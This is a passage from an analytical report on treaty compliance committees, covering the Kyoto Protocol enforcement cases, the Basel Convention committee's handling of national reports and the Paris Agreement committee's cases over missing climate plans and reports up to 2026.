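| Kazakhstan | Between 2018 and 2024 | Not given in the list | Not given in the list | Unclassified |
| Liechtenstein | 2024 to September 2025 | Registry unable to retire enough units | Non-compliance, confirmed February 2025; decision on resolution, September 2025 | Emission target, through a registry defect |

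Seven of the twelve cases concerned defective national arrangements and one concerned late reports. These eight reporting failures make up 80 per cent of the ten cases whose subject is known. They would make up two-thirds of all twelve cases even if both unclassified cases concerned emission targets.

Nearly all the countries in the Kyoto committee's cases had sent an inventory, but the reviewers doubted the organisation that produced it. In the Montreal committee's early cases, by contrast, most countries had sent no data.

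### Greece

Greece was the branch's first case. It began with the review of Greece's initial report, the document in which each country calculated its allowance and described how it would account for its emissions. In the first half of 2007, around the time of the review, Greece moved the technical work on its inventory from a contractor to its environment ministry.

The reviewers could not tell who was responsible for what, or how the work would continue without interruption. They had no information about how the contractor had passed on its knowledge to the new team, and no chance to meet the new staff and judge their competence. By early 2008 Greece had given part of the work to another contractor, which raised the same concerns. Greece had also submitted its inventory for 2005 more than seven months late, on 23 November 2007 instead of 15 April.

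The branch held a hearing on 4 and 5 March 2008 and heard from four experts, two of whom had served on the review team. Greece described its new system and its progress. The branch acknowledged the progress but still doubted whether the staff had the necessary skills and could deliver on time, and whether the system would keep working if responsibility for it changed again. It agreed with the experts that only a visit to Greece, combined with a review of an inventory that the new system had produced, could resolve these doubts. On 6 March it adopted by consensus a preliminary finding of non-compliance.

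Greece submitted its next inventory on time in April. The branch replied that one on-time inventory did not by itself demonstrate compliance. On 17 April it confirmed its finding by eight votes to one, and Greece immediately lost its eligibility to trade.

Greece sent a plan on 16 July. In October the branch found that the plan did not contain enough information to assess, and asked for a revised version. Greece submitted one on 27 October and asked for its eligibility back. On 13 November 2008 the branch decided the question was resolved and fully restored Greece's eligibility.

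The branch acted on doubts about whether Greece could keep producing reliable emission figures. It never found that the figures were false or that Greece was over its target. Greece had submitted its initial report, although Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* attributes the case to a failure to establish one. The fault lay in the system behind the report, so a check for missing documents would not have revealed it.

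### Repaired failures and disputed figures

Canada came before the enforcement branch in 2008 over its registry. It had not set one up when reviewers visited, and when they published their report in April 2008, its registry was still not connected to the international transaction log, the central system that checks transfers of units. Canada blamed its procurement procedures, which it had started only in July 2007. An independent assessment found the new registry sufficiently compliant on 12 June 2008, two days before the hearing, and the branch dropped the case on 15 June.

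In doing so, the branch recorded that Canada had been in non-compliance on the date of the review report. Canada asked it to delete that sentence, arguing that the rules let the branch decide only whether a country "is" in compliance, not whether it was. At the chair's direction, the secretariat replied that the proceedings were over but that Canada could attach its comments to the committee's annual report. Canada did so, and the sentence stayed. Canada had won its case but still contested the record of a failure it had repaired, which is further evidence that findings mattered apart from the loss of trade.

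Slovakia's case came closest to a ruling on whether reported emissions were correct. Reviewers had judged some of its 2008 and 2009 estimates for road transport and a group of industrial gases incomplete or not prepared by the required methods. The Protocol allowed reviewers to recommend an adjustment, which replaced the country's figure with one of their own. Slovakia disagreed, so the branch had to decide.

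In July 2012 the branch rejected the adjustment for road transport and applied the one for industrial gases. It also found that Slovakia had a national system, although some of its functions had been partly impaired during the review. The impairment was enough for a finding of non-compliance but not for a suspension. The Montreal committee, by contrast, normally asks the government to correct its own data.

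### Croatia's allowance

Croatia is the hardest case to classify. In August 2009, the reviewers raised two questions about its initial report, one about how it calculated its assigned amount and the other about its commitment period reserve. The reserve was a minimum stock of units that a country had to keep so that it could not sell units it would later need. Croatia's figures differed from the reviewers'.

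Croatia's case counts as neither a reporting failure nor a substantive breach, because it most resembles a baseline revision under the Montreal Protocol. The dispute was about the correct method of calculating the assigned amount, rather than a missing invoice or a typing error. The assigned amount is a country's emission limit, so changing it changes how much the country may emit. The case could arguably be called a reporting failure as well, because Croatia had submitted figures that did not follow the accounting rules.

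The branch found Croatia in non-compliance on 26 November 2009. Two years later it rejected a plan that still did not meet the terms of that decision. On 27 December 2011 Croatia agreed to accept the reviewers' values for both figures. The secretariat entered them in its database, and the branch restored Croatia's eligibility on 8 February 2012. Croatia did not have to rebuild an office or collect new data, but its suspension was the longest of the five because the branch would not restore eligibility while the two sides disagreed about the size of the limit.

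### Liechtenstein and the emission targets

A country could miss its target only after the commitment period had ended and an additional period for obtaining units had expired. The branch therefore could not rule on targets for 2008 to 2012 during its busiest years, and all the cases up to Slovakia's came before the additional period expired.

Liechtenstein's case arose at the same stage of the second commitment period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on preliminary examination*, the question came from the review of a report that Liechtenstein submitted in 2023, after the additional period expired. The branch adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance on 31 October 2024 and confirmed it on 4 February 2025.

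Liechtenstein's emission commitment was directly at issue. UNFCCC's *Decision on review and assessment of compliance action plan* (2025) explains that Liechtenstein had to ensure its registry could retire enough units before the branch could conclude that the country had met its commitment. This condition concerned whether the registry worked, and it does not show that Liechtenstein had emitted more than its units could cover. A country with plenty of units would fail the same test if its registry could not process them.

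This was legally a substantive breach, because a country meets its target by retiring units, but in practice it resembled Canada's registry case of 2008. The branch dealt with the matter again in UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2025), adopted on 23 September. So one of the cases with a known subject was about a target, but the branch is not known to have found in any of them that a country emitted too much.

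### Reviewers as a filter

Nearly every matter the enforcement branch considered had first gone through a review team, and the teams referred very few. By October 2008 the committee had received 36 reviews of initial reports, and two of them, on Greece and Canada, raised questions of implementation. It later received 36 reviews of countries' 2011 submissions, and only the one on Slovakia raised any.

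The list therefore records what reviewers chose to refer. They had broad discretion, so for similar weaknesses one team could record a question of implementation while another only recommended an improvement. That choice could decide whether a country kept its trading rights. A low number of questions might mean that most countries had sound systems, or that reviewers were reluctant to expose governments to a penalty.

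Some problems seem to have stopped at the recommendation stage. In 2015 members of the facilitative branch read a number of review reports and found recommendations repeated from earlier reviews, as well as qualified phrases such as "generally complete". They noted that it was sometimes hard to tell how serious an issue was. A repeated recommendation shows that a problem could persist for years without becoming a case, though it does not prove that a country broke a mandatory rule.

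In its first case, the committee asked the experts whether all review teams used the methods that the team for Greece had used. Countries facing the enforcement branch raised the same issue in their defence. In 2008 the committee warned that inconsistency and a shortage of experts could seriously compromise the reviews it depended on.

The committee responded by working with the reviewers to improve consistency. Its officers attended meetings of the lead reviewers, and the two groups held joint workshops in 2013 and 2015, the second with 25 committee members and alternates and 50 reviewers. These efforts came after most of the suspensions. The branch's preliminary examination offered some protection against weak referrals. The Slovak decision shows that the branch was prepared to overrule reviewers, but it could not act on a question they had never raised.

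The rules allowed intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations to submit factual information, but none did so in the Greek or Canadian cases, and none had submitted any to the facilitative branch by 2017.

### Late reports at the facilitative branch

The facilitative branch's only formal case began in May 2006. South Africa, acting for the main group of developing countries, complained that fifteen industrialised countries were late with their national communications, the periodic reports on climate policy. The fifteen included Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia.

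Latvia and Slovenia had sent their reports by the time the branch considered the matter, and it decided not to proceed against them. The branch could not reach consensus on the other thirteen, and neither the proposal to proceed nor the proposal not to proceed won the three-quarters majority then required. The branch reported this result in June 2006, without having ruled on any of the late reports.

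The UNFCCC lists the complaint as one case, but counting each country and obligation separately makes it fifteen cases of late reporting. Adding these to the enforcement branch's twelve cases brings the reporting failures to at least 23 of 27, or 85 per cent. This count makes the committee's caseload look even more dominated by reporting, although none of the fifteen added cases led to a finding of any kind.

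The failed vote left the committee unsure what it could do about a missing national communication. Review teams had no report to examine, so they sent no question to the enforcement branch. In 2007 the committee asked the Protocol's parties whether they wanted it to act on such delays. The parties expressed concern but gave no guidance. By October 2008 Luxembourg's report was nearly three years overdue. When the committee asked again in 2009, the parties urged the late countries to report but still did not clarify the committee's role.

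The branch then began writing letters. In July 2010 its chair asked Monaco whether it needed help with an overdue communication. Monaco promised it by early November, missed that date, received a second letter and submitted the document in March 2011. Monaco was also late with its next communication, and told the branch in June 2014 that it needed no support. Four years later it was before the enforcement branch over delays in its annual inventory reports. The letters may have sped up individual documents, but Monaco continued to report late.

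### Early warning and Canada's withdrawal

The facilitative branch could also warn countries that seemed likely to miss their emission targets. It agreed on working arrangements for this only in February 2012, in the last year of the first commitment period. A background paper drew its attention to Austria, Canada, Croatia and Italy. The branch found too little information to issue a warning to Austria, Croatia or Italy, and by September 2014 it had concluded that all three were on track.

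Canada's target was 6 per cent below its base-year emissions, but its projected emissions for 2008 to 2012 were 21 per cent above the base-year level, or about 29 per cent more than its allowance. Canada could have covered the difference by buying units, but it told the reviewers that it did not plan to make significant use of the market mechanisms. The reviewers recorded their "strong concern" that Canada could fail to comply.

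By the time the branch took up the matter, Canada had given notice that it was withdrawing from the Protocol. The withdrawal would take effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the commitment period. The branch noted that Canada was still a party, and its chair wrote to Canada on 9 February 2012 to offer a dialogue and advice.

Canada replied on 5 April that further engagement had little value because it would no longer be a party when the committee assessed compliance. It said it stood by a separate, non-binding pledge to cut emissions by 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020. The branch published the letters and closed the matter in October 2012.

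The twelve enforcement cases therefore include Canada's unfinished registry but not its projected overrun. The reporting system had worked in one important respect, since Canada's own reports and the expert review revealed the likely breach before the period ended. But the Protocol allowed a country to leave on a year's notice, and the enforcement branch could rule on a target only after the period was over. Canada left before then and avoided both a finding and the penalty deduction from its next allowance.

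## Why has the Basel Convention committee worked mainly on national reports?

The secretariat brings most of the Basel committee's individual cases, and at first it could bring cases only about countries' annual reports. The committee's caseload is therefore poor evidence of how often countries break the Convention's other rules. Reporting failures were also very common. About 40 per cent of the parties sent no report for 2019.

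### The annual report

The Convention requires a country that exports hazardous waste to notify the countries that will receive the shipment or that it will pass through, and to obtain their written consent. Each party must also report by the end of every year on the previous calendar year. The report covers the waste the country exported and imported, how it disposed of waste, and the laws it has in place.

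Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Basel Convention sets no general national quota, so its secretariat cannot compare a country's figures with a limit. A typical breach would be a shipment without consent, but a country's report lists only the illegal shipments that its authorities have already caught and dealt with.

The figures are hard to assemble, partly because countries define waste differently. The Convention defines hazardous waste by its origin, composition and characteristics, but countries may add other wastes to the definition and often use different categories in national statistics. One load can therefore count as hazardous in the exporting country and as ordinary waste in the importing one. In 2012 the committee recommended that countries get help, on request, to make their classifications compatible with the Convention's, according to IISD (2012), a research institute that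 follows environmental negotiations.

Many countries also lacked a national inventory, which records how much hazardous waste a country generates and what happens to it. Without one, an official filling in the form has little to draw on except shipping papers. Several agencies may hold these papers, since an environment ministry usually approves shipments while customs officers see them cross the border. Rolph Payet, who heads the secretariat, said in the Basel Convention's *The Compliance Committees of the Basel and Rotterdam Conventions meet back-to-back* (2022) that carrying out the treaty as a whole required a vast number of sectors and stakeholders in each country.

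In some countries the secretariat did not know whom to ask. A Basel Convention briefing (2023) shows that five parties appeared to have no working contact details for their focal point, the office that handles correspondence about the treaty. Grenada had not yet named its contacts.

### The secretariat's limited trigger

A case about an individual country starts with a "specific submission", which can reach the committee in three ways:

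- A party can submit its own case if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
- A party can submit a case about another party if the two are directly involved with each other under the Convention, for example through a waste shipment. It must first inform the other government and try to settle the matter.
- The secretariat can submit a case if it learns of a possible difficulty with certain duties, originally only the annual report. It consults the country first.

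The committee first met in 2003 and had received no submissions by the parties' ninth conference in 2008. According to the Basel Convention, the committee offered five possible reasons. Neither it nor civil society groups could open a case, and the secretariat's power to open one was too narrow. There was no money to help a country once the committee had established that it was in difficulty. Governments also did not understand that the procedure was meant to help them.

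The narrow trigger explains why the committee had no secretariat cases on other subjects, but not why it had no cases at all, since the secretariat already had the power to refer countries over their reports. The secretariat then made nine submissions under the same trigger, which the committee considered in March 2011. The secretariat seems to have changed how it used its power. The parties had told the committee in 2008 to address the lack of submissions, which may have encouraged the secretariat to act.

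The committee asked the parties to widen the secretariat's power to refer cases to it, and to let it open cases itself. The parties extended the secretariat's power to cover the duty to name a focal point and a competent authority, the office that handles notices of waste shipments. This was a small extension, since naming an office, like filing a report, is paperwork. The parties did not give the committee a general power to open cases against individual countries.

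The parties did more about funding. From 2012 they let the committee use an implementation fund to support "compliance action plans", in which a country sets out how it will fix its problem. Colombia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland contributed to the fund. It has paid for work in nine countries: Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Oman, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Togo.

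### Counting the submissions

In an undated overview of submissions, the Basel Convention records none by one party about another. The other two triggers produced the following submissions at the meetings for which figures are available:

| Date | Submissions | By the party itself | By the secretariat | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 2008 conference | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| March 2011 | 10 | 1 | 9 | National reports in all nine secretariat cases |
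| November 2022 | 8 considered, of 14 open | 2 | 6 | National reports in six, legislation in two |
| June 2026 | 11 parties | Not stated | Not stated | National reports and legislation |

These rows overlap because cases stay open for years, so adding them up would count some countries several times.

Counting countries avoids that problem. At least 18 parties have come before the committee individually. Nine did so in 2012: Bhutan, Cabo Verde, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Oman, Swaziland and Togo. The Central African Republic had done so by 2014, and the Bahamas, Burkina Faso and Equatorial Guinea did so at the 2020–2021 meeting. The Cook Islands, Gabon, Mauritania, Nauru and Syria were before the committee in 2022.

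The titles of the committee's decisions help show who submitted each case. *Submission regarding Bhutan*, on the United Nations treaty portal InforMEA, lists decisions on submissions "by" one country and "regarding" others. Since the Convention's overview records no case submitted by one party about another, a submission "regarding" a country almost certainly came from the secretariat. The titles and the agenda for the 2022 meeting, reproduced by the chemicals news service Chemycal, indicate that the secretariat submitted cases on at least 13 of the 18 countries. Those cases must have concerned either reports or national contacts, because the secretariat could refer nothing else.

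The Central African Republic and Togo submitted cases about their own legislation. Lacking a law is more than a reporting failure, because a government without one may have no legal means to stop an illegal shipment. These two cases suggest that the committee's work might be more varied if more countries came forward. Both countries received money from the implementation fund, so they had something to gain by admitting a problem, as governments did in the Montreal committee's early years.

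The committee learns about legislation mainly from what governments tell it. By 2022, 49 parties had checked their own laws against a list of the Convention's requirements, and 30 of them said their laws covered every requirement. Another 23 parties had either said nothing about their legislation or said they had none. The committee asked them why, and three replied.

The submissions also cover only a small part of the reporting problem. About 75 countries, or 40 per cent of the parties, sent no report for 2019, but the committee had only 14 open submissions in 2022, and some of those were about legislation. The other countries that didn't report appear only in the committee's yearly scores.

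### How the committee scores reports

The scoring tests whether a report arrived by the deadline and whether it is complete. For the 2013 reports, the secretariat checked completeness question by question and published a result for each country. The Basel Convention's *National reporting compliance performance* records that the secretariat then invited governments to comment and set a deadline of 31 August 2016 for those that had not yet sent a report. By the end of October, 94 parties, about half the membership, still had not sent a report for 2013.

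The parties have since revised both the criteria and the targets. They adopted new scoring criteria at their 2017 conference, and the committee has used these for reports from 2014 onwards. Later scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those for 2013 and earlier. The briefing from the Basel Convention gives draft results for 2018 and 2019:

| Share of parties | 2018 | 2019 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
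| Sent a complete report on time | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Sent a complete report, on time or late | 30% | 34% | 50% |
| Sent any report | 58% | 60% | 70% |

Each row includes the one above it, so subtraction gives the size of each type of failure. For 2019, 9 per cent of parties sent a complete report late, 26 per cent sent an incomplete report and 40 per cent sent nothing. Incomplete reports were nearly three times as common as complete but late ones, which suggests that, for countries that did report, the form was a bigger obstacle than the deadline.

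The committee announced in 2022 that the parties had, for the first time, met the target for complete reports sent on time. They met it only for the 2019 reports, and they missed the other two targets in both years. The target they met was also modest, since it required only a quarter of the parties to send complete reports on time.

Reporting has improved slowly since 2013, when about half the parties sent no report. The figures also depend on when the secretariat counts, because some reports arrive years late.

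### The finding of 2012

The bleakest assessment of the reporting record came in November 2012, when the committee noted that no party had met the annual reporting duty for both 2009 and 2010. IISD reported the finding but did not explain what counted as meeting the duty.

The committee most likely meant sending a complete report on time in each of the two years, not just sending any report. At the same meeting it proposed that 30 per cent of the reports for 2011 should arrive on time and 20 per cent should be complete. Those targets would have been strange if no country had managed to file a report two years in a row.

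On that reading, a country would have failed if it left one question blank in one of its two reports, or if it filed both a week late. The finding is still striking, but it does not show how many countries filed no report at all. It would be wrong to quote it as evidence that no party reported.

### Scores for 2022 and 2023

The committee is now scoring the reports for 2022 and 2023. According to the Basel Convention's *National reporting*, it must use the 2017 criteria and the targets that the parties adopted at their fifteenth conference. These appear to be the 25, 50 and 70 per cent targets that the committee applied to the reports for 2018 and 2019. The parties have also asked it to propose new targets for reports from 2024 onwards.

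The secretariat circulated draft scores in April 2026 and a revised version in September, and the committee's next session begins on 12 October. Governments can comment on draft scores, as the committee allowed them to do for 2018 and 2019, so the results can change after they first appear.

None of these scores measures accuracy, so a country that answers every question by 31 December gets full marks even if its figures are wrong. The committee has begun to look at accuracy separately. For its 2024 meeting, the secretariat checked the waste movement tables in the reports for 2020 and 2021 for discrepancies, such as an export that the receiving country did not record as an import. Ten parties commented, including Argentina, Canada and the European Union. According to the Basel Convention, the review was meant to improve national reporting in general, so a discrepancy did not automatically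 become a case against either country.

### Bhutan and Togo

Bhutan was one of the first countries to receive money for its reporting problem. In November 2012 the committee approved its action plan, which centred on a national inventory of hazardous waste, and allocated up to US$50,000. InforMEA records when each of Bhutan's reports arrived:

| Reporting year | Date sent | Delay after the deadline |
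|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 22 July 2011 | 7 months |
| 2010 | 16 January 2013 | 12 months |
| 2011 | 16 January 2013 | 16 days |
| 2012 | 5 August 2016 | 31 months |
| 2013 | 12 September 2016 | 20 months |
| 2014 | 12 September 2016 | 8 months |
| 2015 | 26 December 2017 | 12 months |
| 2016 | 28 September 2018 | 9 months |
| 2017 | 31 December 2018 | None |
| 2018 | 31 December 2019 | None |

Bhutan sent two overdue reports about two months after the committee approved its plan. It then sent nothing for three and a half years, and it did not meet a deadline until December 2018, six years after the approval. The money may have helped Bhutan build up its data, but it did not quickly lead to regular reports.

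Deadlines and personal contact may also have helped Bhutan to report. It sent its 2013 report twelve days after the special deadline of 31 August 2016. It first reported on time two months after its representatives attended a committee session on 31 October 2018. The timing fits Victor's view that invitations from the Montreal committee worked by giving governments a deadline, though one country's record isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the money. The dates also don't show whether the reports were complete or their figures correct. Bhutan's case was still on the agenda of the committee's fourteenth meeting, which began in June 2020.

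Togo's dealings with the committee lasted longer. Its first action plan, approved at the same meeting as Bhutan's, also aimed to produce an inventory and had the same maximum sum. Togo's representatives attended the October 2018 session too. At the fourteenth meeting the committee adopted at least four decisions on Togo, and InforMEA's *Submission by Togo* tags one of them as concerning the allocation of funds. By 2022 the committee was reviewing an action plan for Togo's legislation, and it adopted another decision on Togo in June 2024, according to ECOLEX's *Submission by Togo* (2024), an entry in an environmental law database.

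Because the issue moved from an inventory to legislation, Togo had at least two problems under the Convention, which count as two cases under the rule used here. Togo's matter was still unresolved after twelve years of attention from the committee. Liberia's case also took about a decade. The committee reminded Liberia of its reporting duties in 2012 and declared the case resolved in November 2022.

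### Parties that stay silent

The Basel committee has few options when a country does not respond to help. Under paragraph 20 of its terms of reference, it can recommend that the parties provide further support or issue a cautionary statement. It cannot recommend a suspension of trade like the one the Montreal parties imposed on North Korea.

In 2019 the parties asked the committee to consider whether it needed other measures. According to an earlier edition of the Basel Convention's *National reporting*, the request covered countries that had sent no report for two or more years, starting with the report for 2015, due in 2016. The secretariat prepared a paper on such measures for the committee's 2024 meeting.

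In 2025 the parties returned the question to the committee, asking it to review measures for countries that have missed reports for five or more years, starting with the report for 2018. The change from two years to five leaves out many countries with shorter gaps. It also suggests that governments were in no hurry to penalise countries for not reporting. Six years after the first request, they were still asking for a review, and the committee must report back in time for their conference in April 2027.

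### The meeting of June 2026

The committee met in Geneva from 18 to 21 June 2026 and considered a record number of submissions. It dealt directly with eleven parties on national reports and legislation, and it approved a voluntary action plan. BRS Conventions' *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees* (2026), a press release from the secretariat that the Basel Convention shares with two chemicals treaties, reports that the committee's general work on national reporting advanced. It gives no reporting rates and mentions no new measures against countries that have not reported.

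The secretariat may be referring more of the countries that were already failing to report, and more governments may be seeking help, so a record number of submissions does not necessarily mean that compliance has worsened. The committee planned to finish its recommendations on general issues online between 12 and 16 October 2026, and to return to the individual submissions in February 2027.

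## What can the Paris Agreement committee examine, and what has it found?

The Paris Agreement committee can open a case without a country's consent only when a required document is missing or the country has skipped a required session. In April 2025 it opened 208 cases, all over missing climate plans and reports. By July 2026 the documents had arrived in 72 per cent of those cases, and the committee had not opened any case about the content of a report.

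### The mandate

The parties set the committee's rules in 2018, in decision 20/CMA.1. The committee has 12 members and 12 alternates, according to the list in UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). Paragraph 22(a) of the rules lists four failures that start a case:

- A party has not communicated or maintained an NDC in the public registry.
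- A party has not submitted a mandatory report. The reports cover its emissions inventory, its progress towards its NDC and, for developed countries, the support they have given to others. They normally arrive together in the biennial transparency report (BTR).
- A party has not taken part in the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which other governments question it about its efforts.
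- A developed country has not sent its two-yearly communication on the climate finance it expects to provide.

Before each meeting, the secretariat tells the committee which documents have arrived. The committee then decides whether to open a "consideration of issues" for the parties with missing documents, and it can do so without a complaint from another government.

Paragraph 22(b) covers submitted reports that do not follow the reporting rules. UNFCCC explains that the committee may consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with those rules, but only if the party consents. It must work from the recommendations of the experts who reviewed the report and any written comments the party made during the review. Paragraph 32 separately lets the committee identify systemic issues, meaning problems that a number of parties share, and bring them to the annual meeting of the Agreement's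 parties.

The committee cannot use any of these routes to hear a case about a missed emission target, because the Agreement does not oblige parties to meet their targets. It obliges each party to prepare an NDC and to take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. A country that promises a 40 per cent cut and delivers 20 per cent has not broken the Agreement by falling short. It must still report on its progress, and leaving that information out would be a reporting failure.

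A missing NDC could be classed as a reporting failure, because an NDC has a deadline and its absence is as easy to detect as that of a report. But an NDC sets out what a government intends to do, and submitting one is the main duty under the Agreement, so this report counts missing NDCs separately. On that basis, 37 of the 208 cases (18 per cent) were reporting failures. Counting NDCs as reports would raise the share to 100 per cent. Neither figure is evidence for the common claim about compliance committees, because the Paris rules do not allow the committee to consider exceeded targets.

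### Tracing the 208

The first biennial transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024 and the new round of nationally determined contributions (NDCs) by 10 February 2025. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) records that when the committee's meeting ended on 4 April 2025, 171 parties had not communicated a new NDC and 37 had not submitted one or more of the mandatory reports. These add up to the 208 cases given in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

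C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, counted cases as countries and wrote that the committee had found 208 parties in default, although the Agreement had only 195 parties at the time. The 208 came from adding the 171 parties on the NDC list to the 37 with missing reports. Only 24 parties were absent from the NDC list, so at least 13 of the 37 were on both lists. The true number of parties in default was therefore between 171 and 195.

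The committee's unit of counting is also slightly broader than one party and one obligation. Of the 37 parties, 30 had sent no emissions inventory, 33 had sent no information on progress towards their NDCs, and two developed countries had sent no information on support to others. Counting each of these duties separately gives 236 cases instead of 208. The committee's later figures can't be broken down this way, so the rest of the count uses the committee's unit.

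The committee decided not to pursue cases over six NDCs, eleven sets of reports and three finance communications that arrived after their deadlines but before the April meeting ended. Including these late documents, 177 of 195 parties (91 per cent) missed the NDC deadline, and 48 of the 120 parties with a binding duty to report (40 per cent) missed the deadline for reports.

The news site Carbon Brief gave a higher figure in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*. The gap may come from different views of which documents counted as new NDCs. The committee's own members disagreed about this. Some thought a new NDC had to run to a later date than the previous one, while others would accept one that improved on it in some other way.

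### The figures for July 2026

The committee's reports show how many cases from April 2025 were still open at the end of each later meeting. The figures for March 2026 come from the UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026).

| End of meeting | Parties without a new NDC | Parties missing a mandatory report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
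| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

In March 2026 the committee opened one more case, its only new one that year up to July. It concerned a party that had no NDC for the current period in the registry. The party then filed a new NDC, and the committee closed the case in July.

By 10 July 2026, 149 of the 194 remaining parties (77 per cent) had communicated new NDCs. (The United States left the Agreement in January 2026.) Of the 119 parties subject to mandatory reporting requirements, 105 (88 per cent) had met them. The other 75 parties are least developed countries and small island states, which may submit BTRs at their discretion, and 28 of them had done so.

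The 45 parties without a new NDC had failed to submit their next plan on time, but they still had older plans in force. The committee found in July that all 194 parties had an NDC in the registry that covered the current period.

There are fewer NDCs than parties covered by them. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency, reported that the registry had recorded 127 new NDCs for 154 parties by 31 August. The European Union probably accounts for the difference of 27, because it files a single NDC for itself and its 27 member states.

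### What happens to a party that does not file

After the April 2025 meeting, the committee notified each party that it had opened a case. It proposed 22 September 2025 as the date for sending any information and offered to discuss an extension with any party that asked for one. When parties replied, the committee told them it could not change the filing deadlines and urged them to send their documents as soon as possible.

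The replies arrived unevenly:

| Period | Replies on NDCs | Replies on reports | NDCs received | Mandatory reports received | Parties still silent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 4 | Not stated |
| July to October 2025 | 63 | 7 | 33 | 5 | Over 45 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 1 | 2 | 75 | 13 | 28 |
| March to July 2026 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 12 |

The columns for replies and documents show numbers of parties. The replies total 103 on NDCs and 18 on reports, but these totals may count some parties more than once. The 63 replies in the second period were sent "on behalf of" parties, which suggests that one letter sometimes covered several countries.

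Governments gave many reasons for the delay. Some said they had too little money, or that the institutions meant to help them were slow or unresponsive. Others said they lacked a working inventory system, emissions data or people who could build models. The reasons also included changes of government, staff turnover, long approval procedures and trouble hiring contractors. A few parties cited political instability, armed conflict or occupation. The committee recorded these explanations but did not name the countries or rule on whether the explanations were justified.

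A party can also ask for a consultation. The committee held four at its meeting in autumn 2025, all online because it had no money to hold them in person. Representatives of funding and technical bodies joined where the party wanted them. Another party asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend. By March 2026 one of the four parties consulted had communicated its NDC, and the committee was still following up with the other three in July. The committee held a first exchange with one more party in July 2026.

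The committee first sent reminders to the parties that did not reply. In March 2026 it decided to write individually to the 28 that had still not replied, asking them to provide information or take part in a consultation. Members also discussed naming parties that continued not to reply, but they disagreed and postponed the decision. In July, when 12 parties had still not replied, members disagreed again about naming them and decided to invite them to a consultation in September.

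The committee's strongest formal measure is a finding of fact, a published statement that a party has failed to meet one of the duties in paragraph 22(a). Up to July 2026, its meeting reports gave the number of defaulting parties but not their names. Members were then still considering how to use the measures available under the rules.

### Did the letters produce the documents?

The secretariat's principal legal adviser, Christine Adam, told the March 2026 meeting that the committee's efforts had helped to resolve 50 of the cases it opened in 2025. According to UNFCCC, she also credited it with building momentum and raising awareness. The committee closed 50 cases in total that year, 41 over NDCs and nine over reports, so her account gives it some credit for every one. But some countries may already have been about to submit their documents when the committee wrote to them.

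The pace of filing did not visibly increase after the first letters. In the 53 days between the NDC deadline and the end of the April 2025 meeting, six parties filed late NDCs without having received a notification. In the next 105 days, eight did. Eleven parties filed late reports in the 94 days before the meeting ended, and four did in the 105 days after. Governments whose documents were nearly ready probably filed first, so a slower pace doesn't prove that the letters had no effect. The letters also gave parties until September to reply, which may have delayed their response.

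The largest group of NDCs, 75, arrived between October 2025 and March 2026. The annual climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 gave governments another reason to finish their plans. Only one party wrote to the committee about its NDC during those months, but the number of silent parties fell from over 45 to 28, so most of those that dropped off the list probably filed their NDCs without ever answering the committee.

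The opposite happened after the committee decided to send individual letters in March 2026. The number of replies rose from three to 19, but only ten NDCs and one set of mandatory reports arrived. The individual letters seem to have been more effective at prompting replies than submissions, although the parties that still had documents outstanding by then may also have had the most difficulty preparing them.

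The least developed countries and small island states provide a rough comparison group, because the committee did not open cases over their BTRs. In April 2025, 61 of these 75 countries had not submitted a BTR, and 14 of the 61 (23 per cent) did so by July 2026. Over the same period, 23 of the 37 parties with open reporting cases (62 per cent) made their overdue submissions. The committee's letters may have raised the submission rate, but the 37 parties also had a binding deadline and, in many cases, better-resourced governments, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the letters.

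### Powers the committee has barely used

The committee began reading expert reviews of BTRs in autumn 2025, when 11 were available. Before its March 2026 meeting, it divided 24 reviews at random among members and alternates, who looked for significant and persistent inconsistencies. They concluded that they needed more training and a set of criteria. In June the secretariat held a session on understanding the reviews, and by July they had 43 to consider. They still had not agreed on what makes an inconsistency significant or persistent.

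The word "persistent" is hard to apply at this stage because countries' second BTRs are not due until 31 December 2026. For most countries, nobody can yet check whether an error has carried over from one report to the next. The committee has said it would help if future reviews listed earlier recommendations that the country had not addressed. It also asked to hear from the Kyoto committee's facilitative branch, whose members had struggled to judge how serious repeated recommendations were.

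Progress also depends on how many reviews the experts conduct. They had conducted 84 by 10 July 2026, and the committee warned that the process needed enough funding before the second round of reports arrived.

The two other grounds for opening a case have not added to the caseload either. By July 2026, 49 parties had taken part in the question sessions and another 37 were due to do so in November. Sessions for the other 108 had yet to be scheduled or held. Twelve parties submitted climate finance communications between 2020 and mid-2025, but committee members disagree about which parties must submit them. Some would go by whether a country describes itself as developed in its BTR, while others would use a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. Until they settle this, the committee cannot be sure whose communication is missing.

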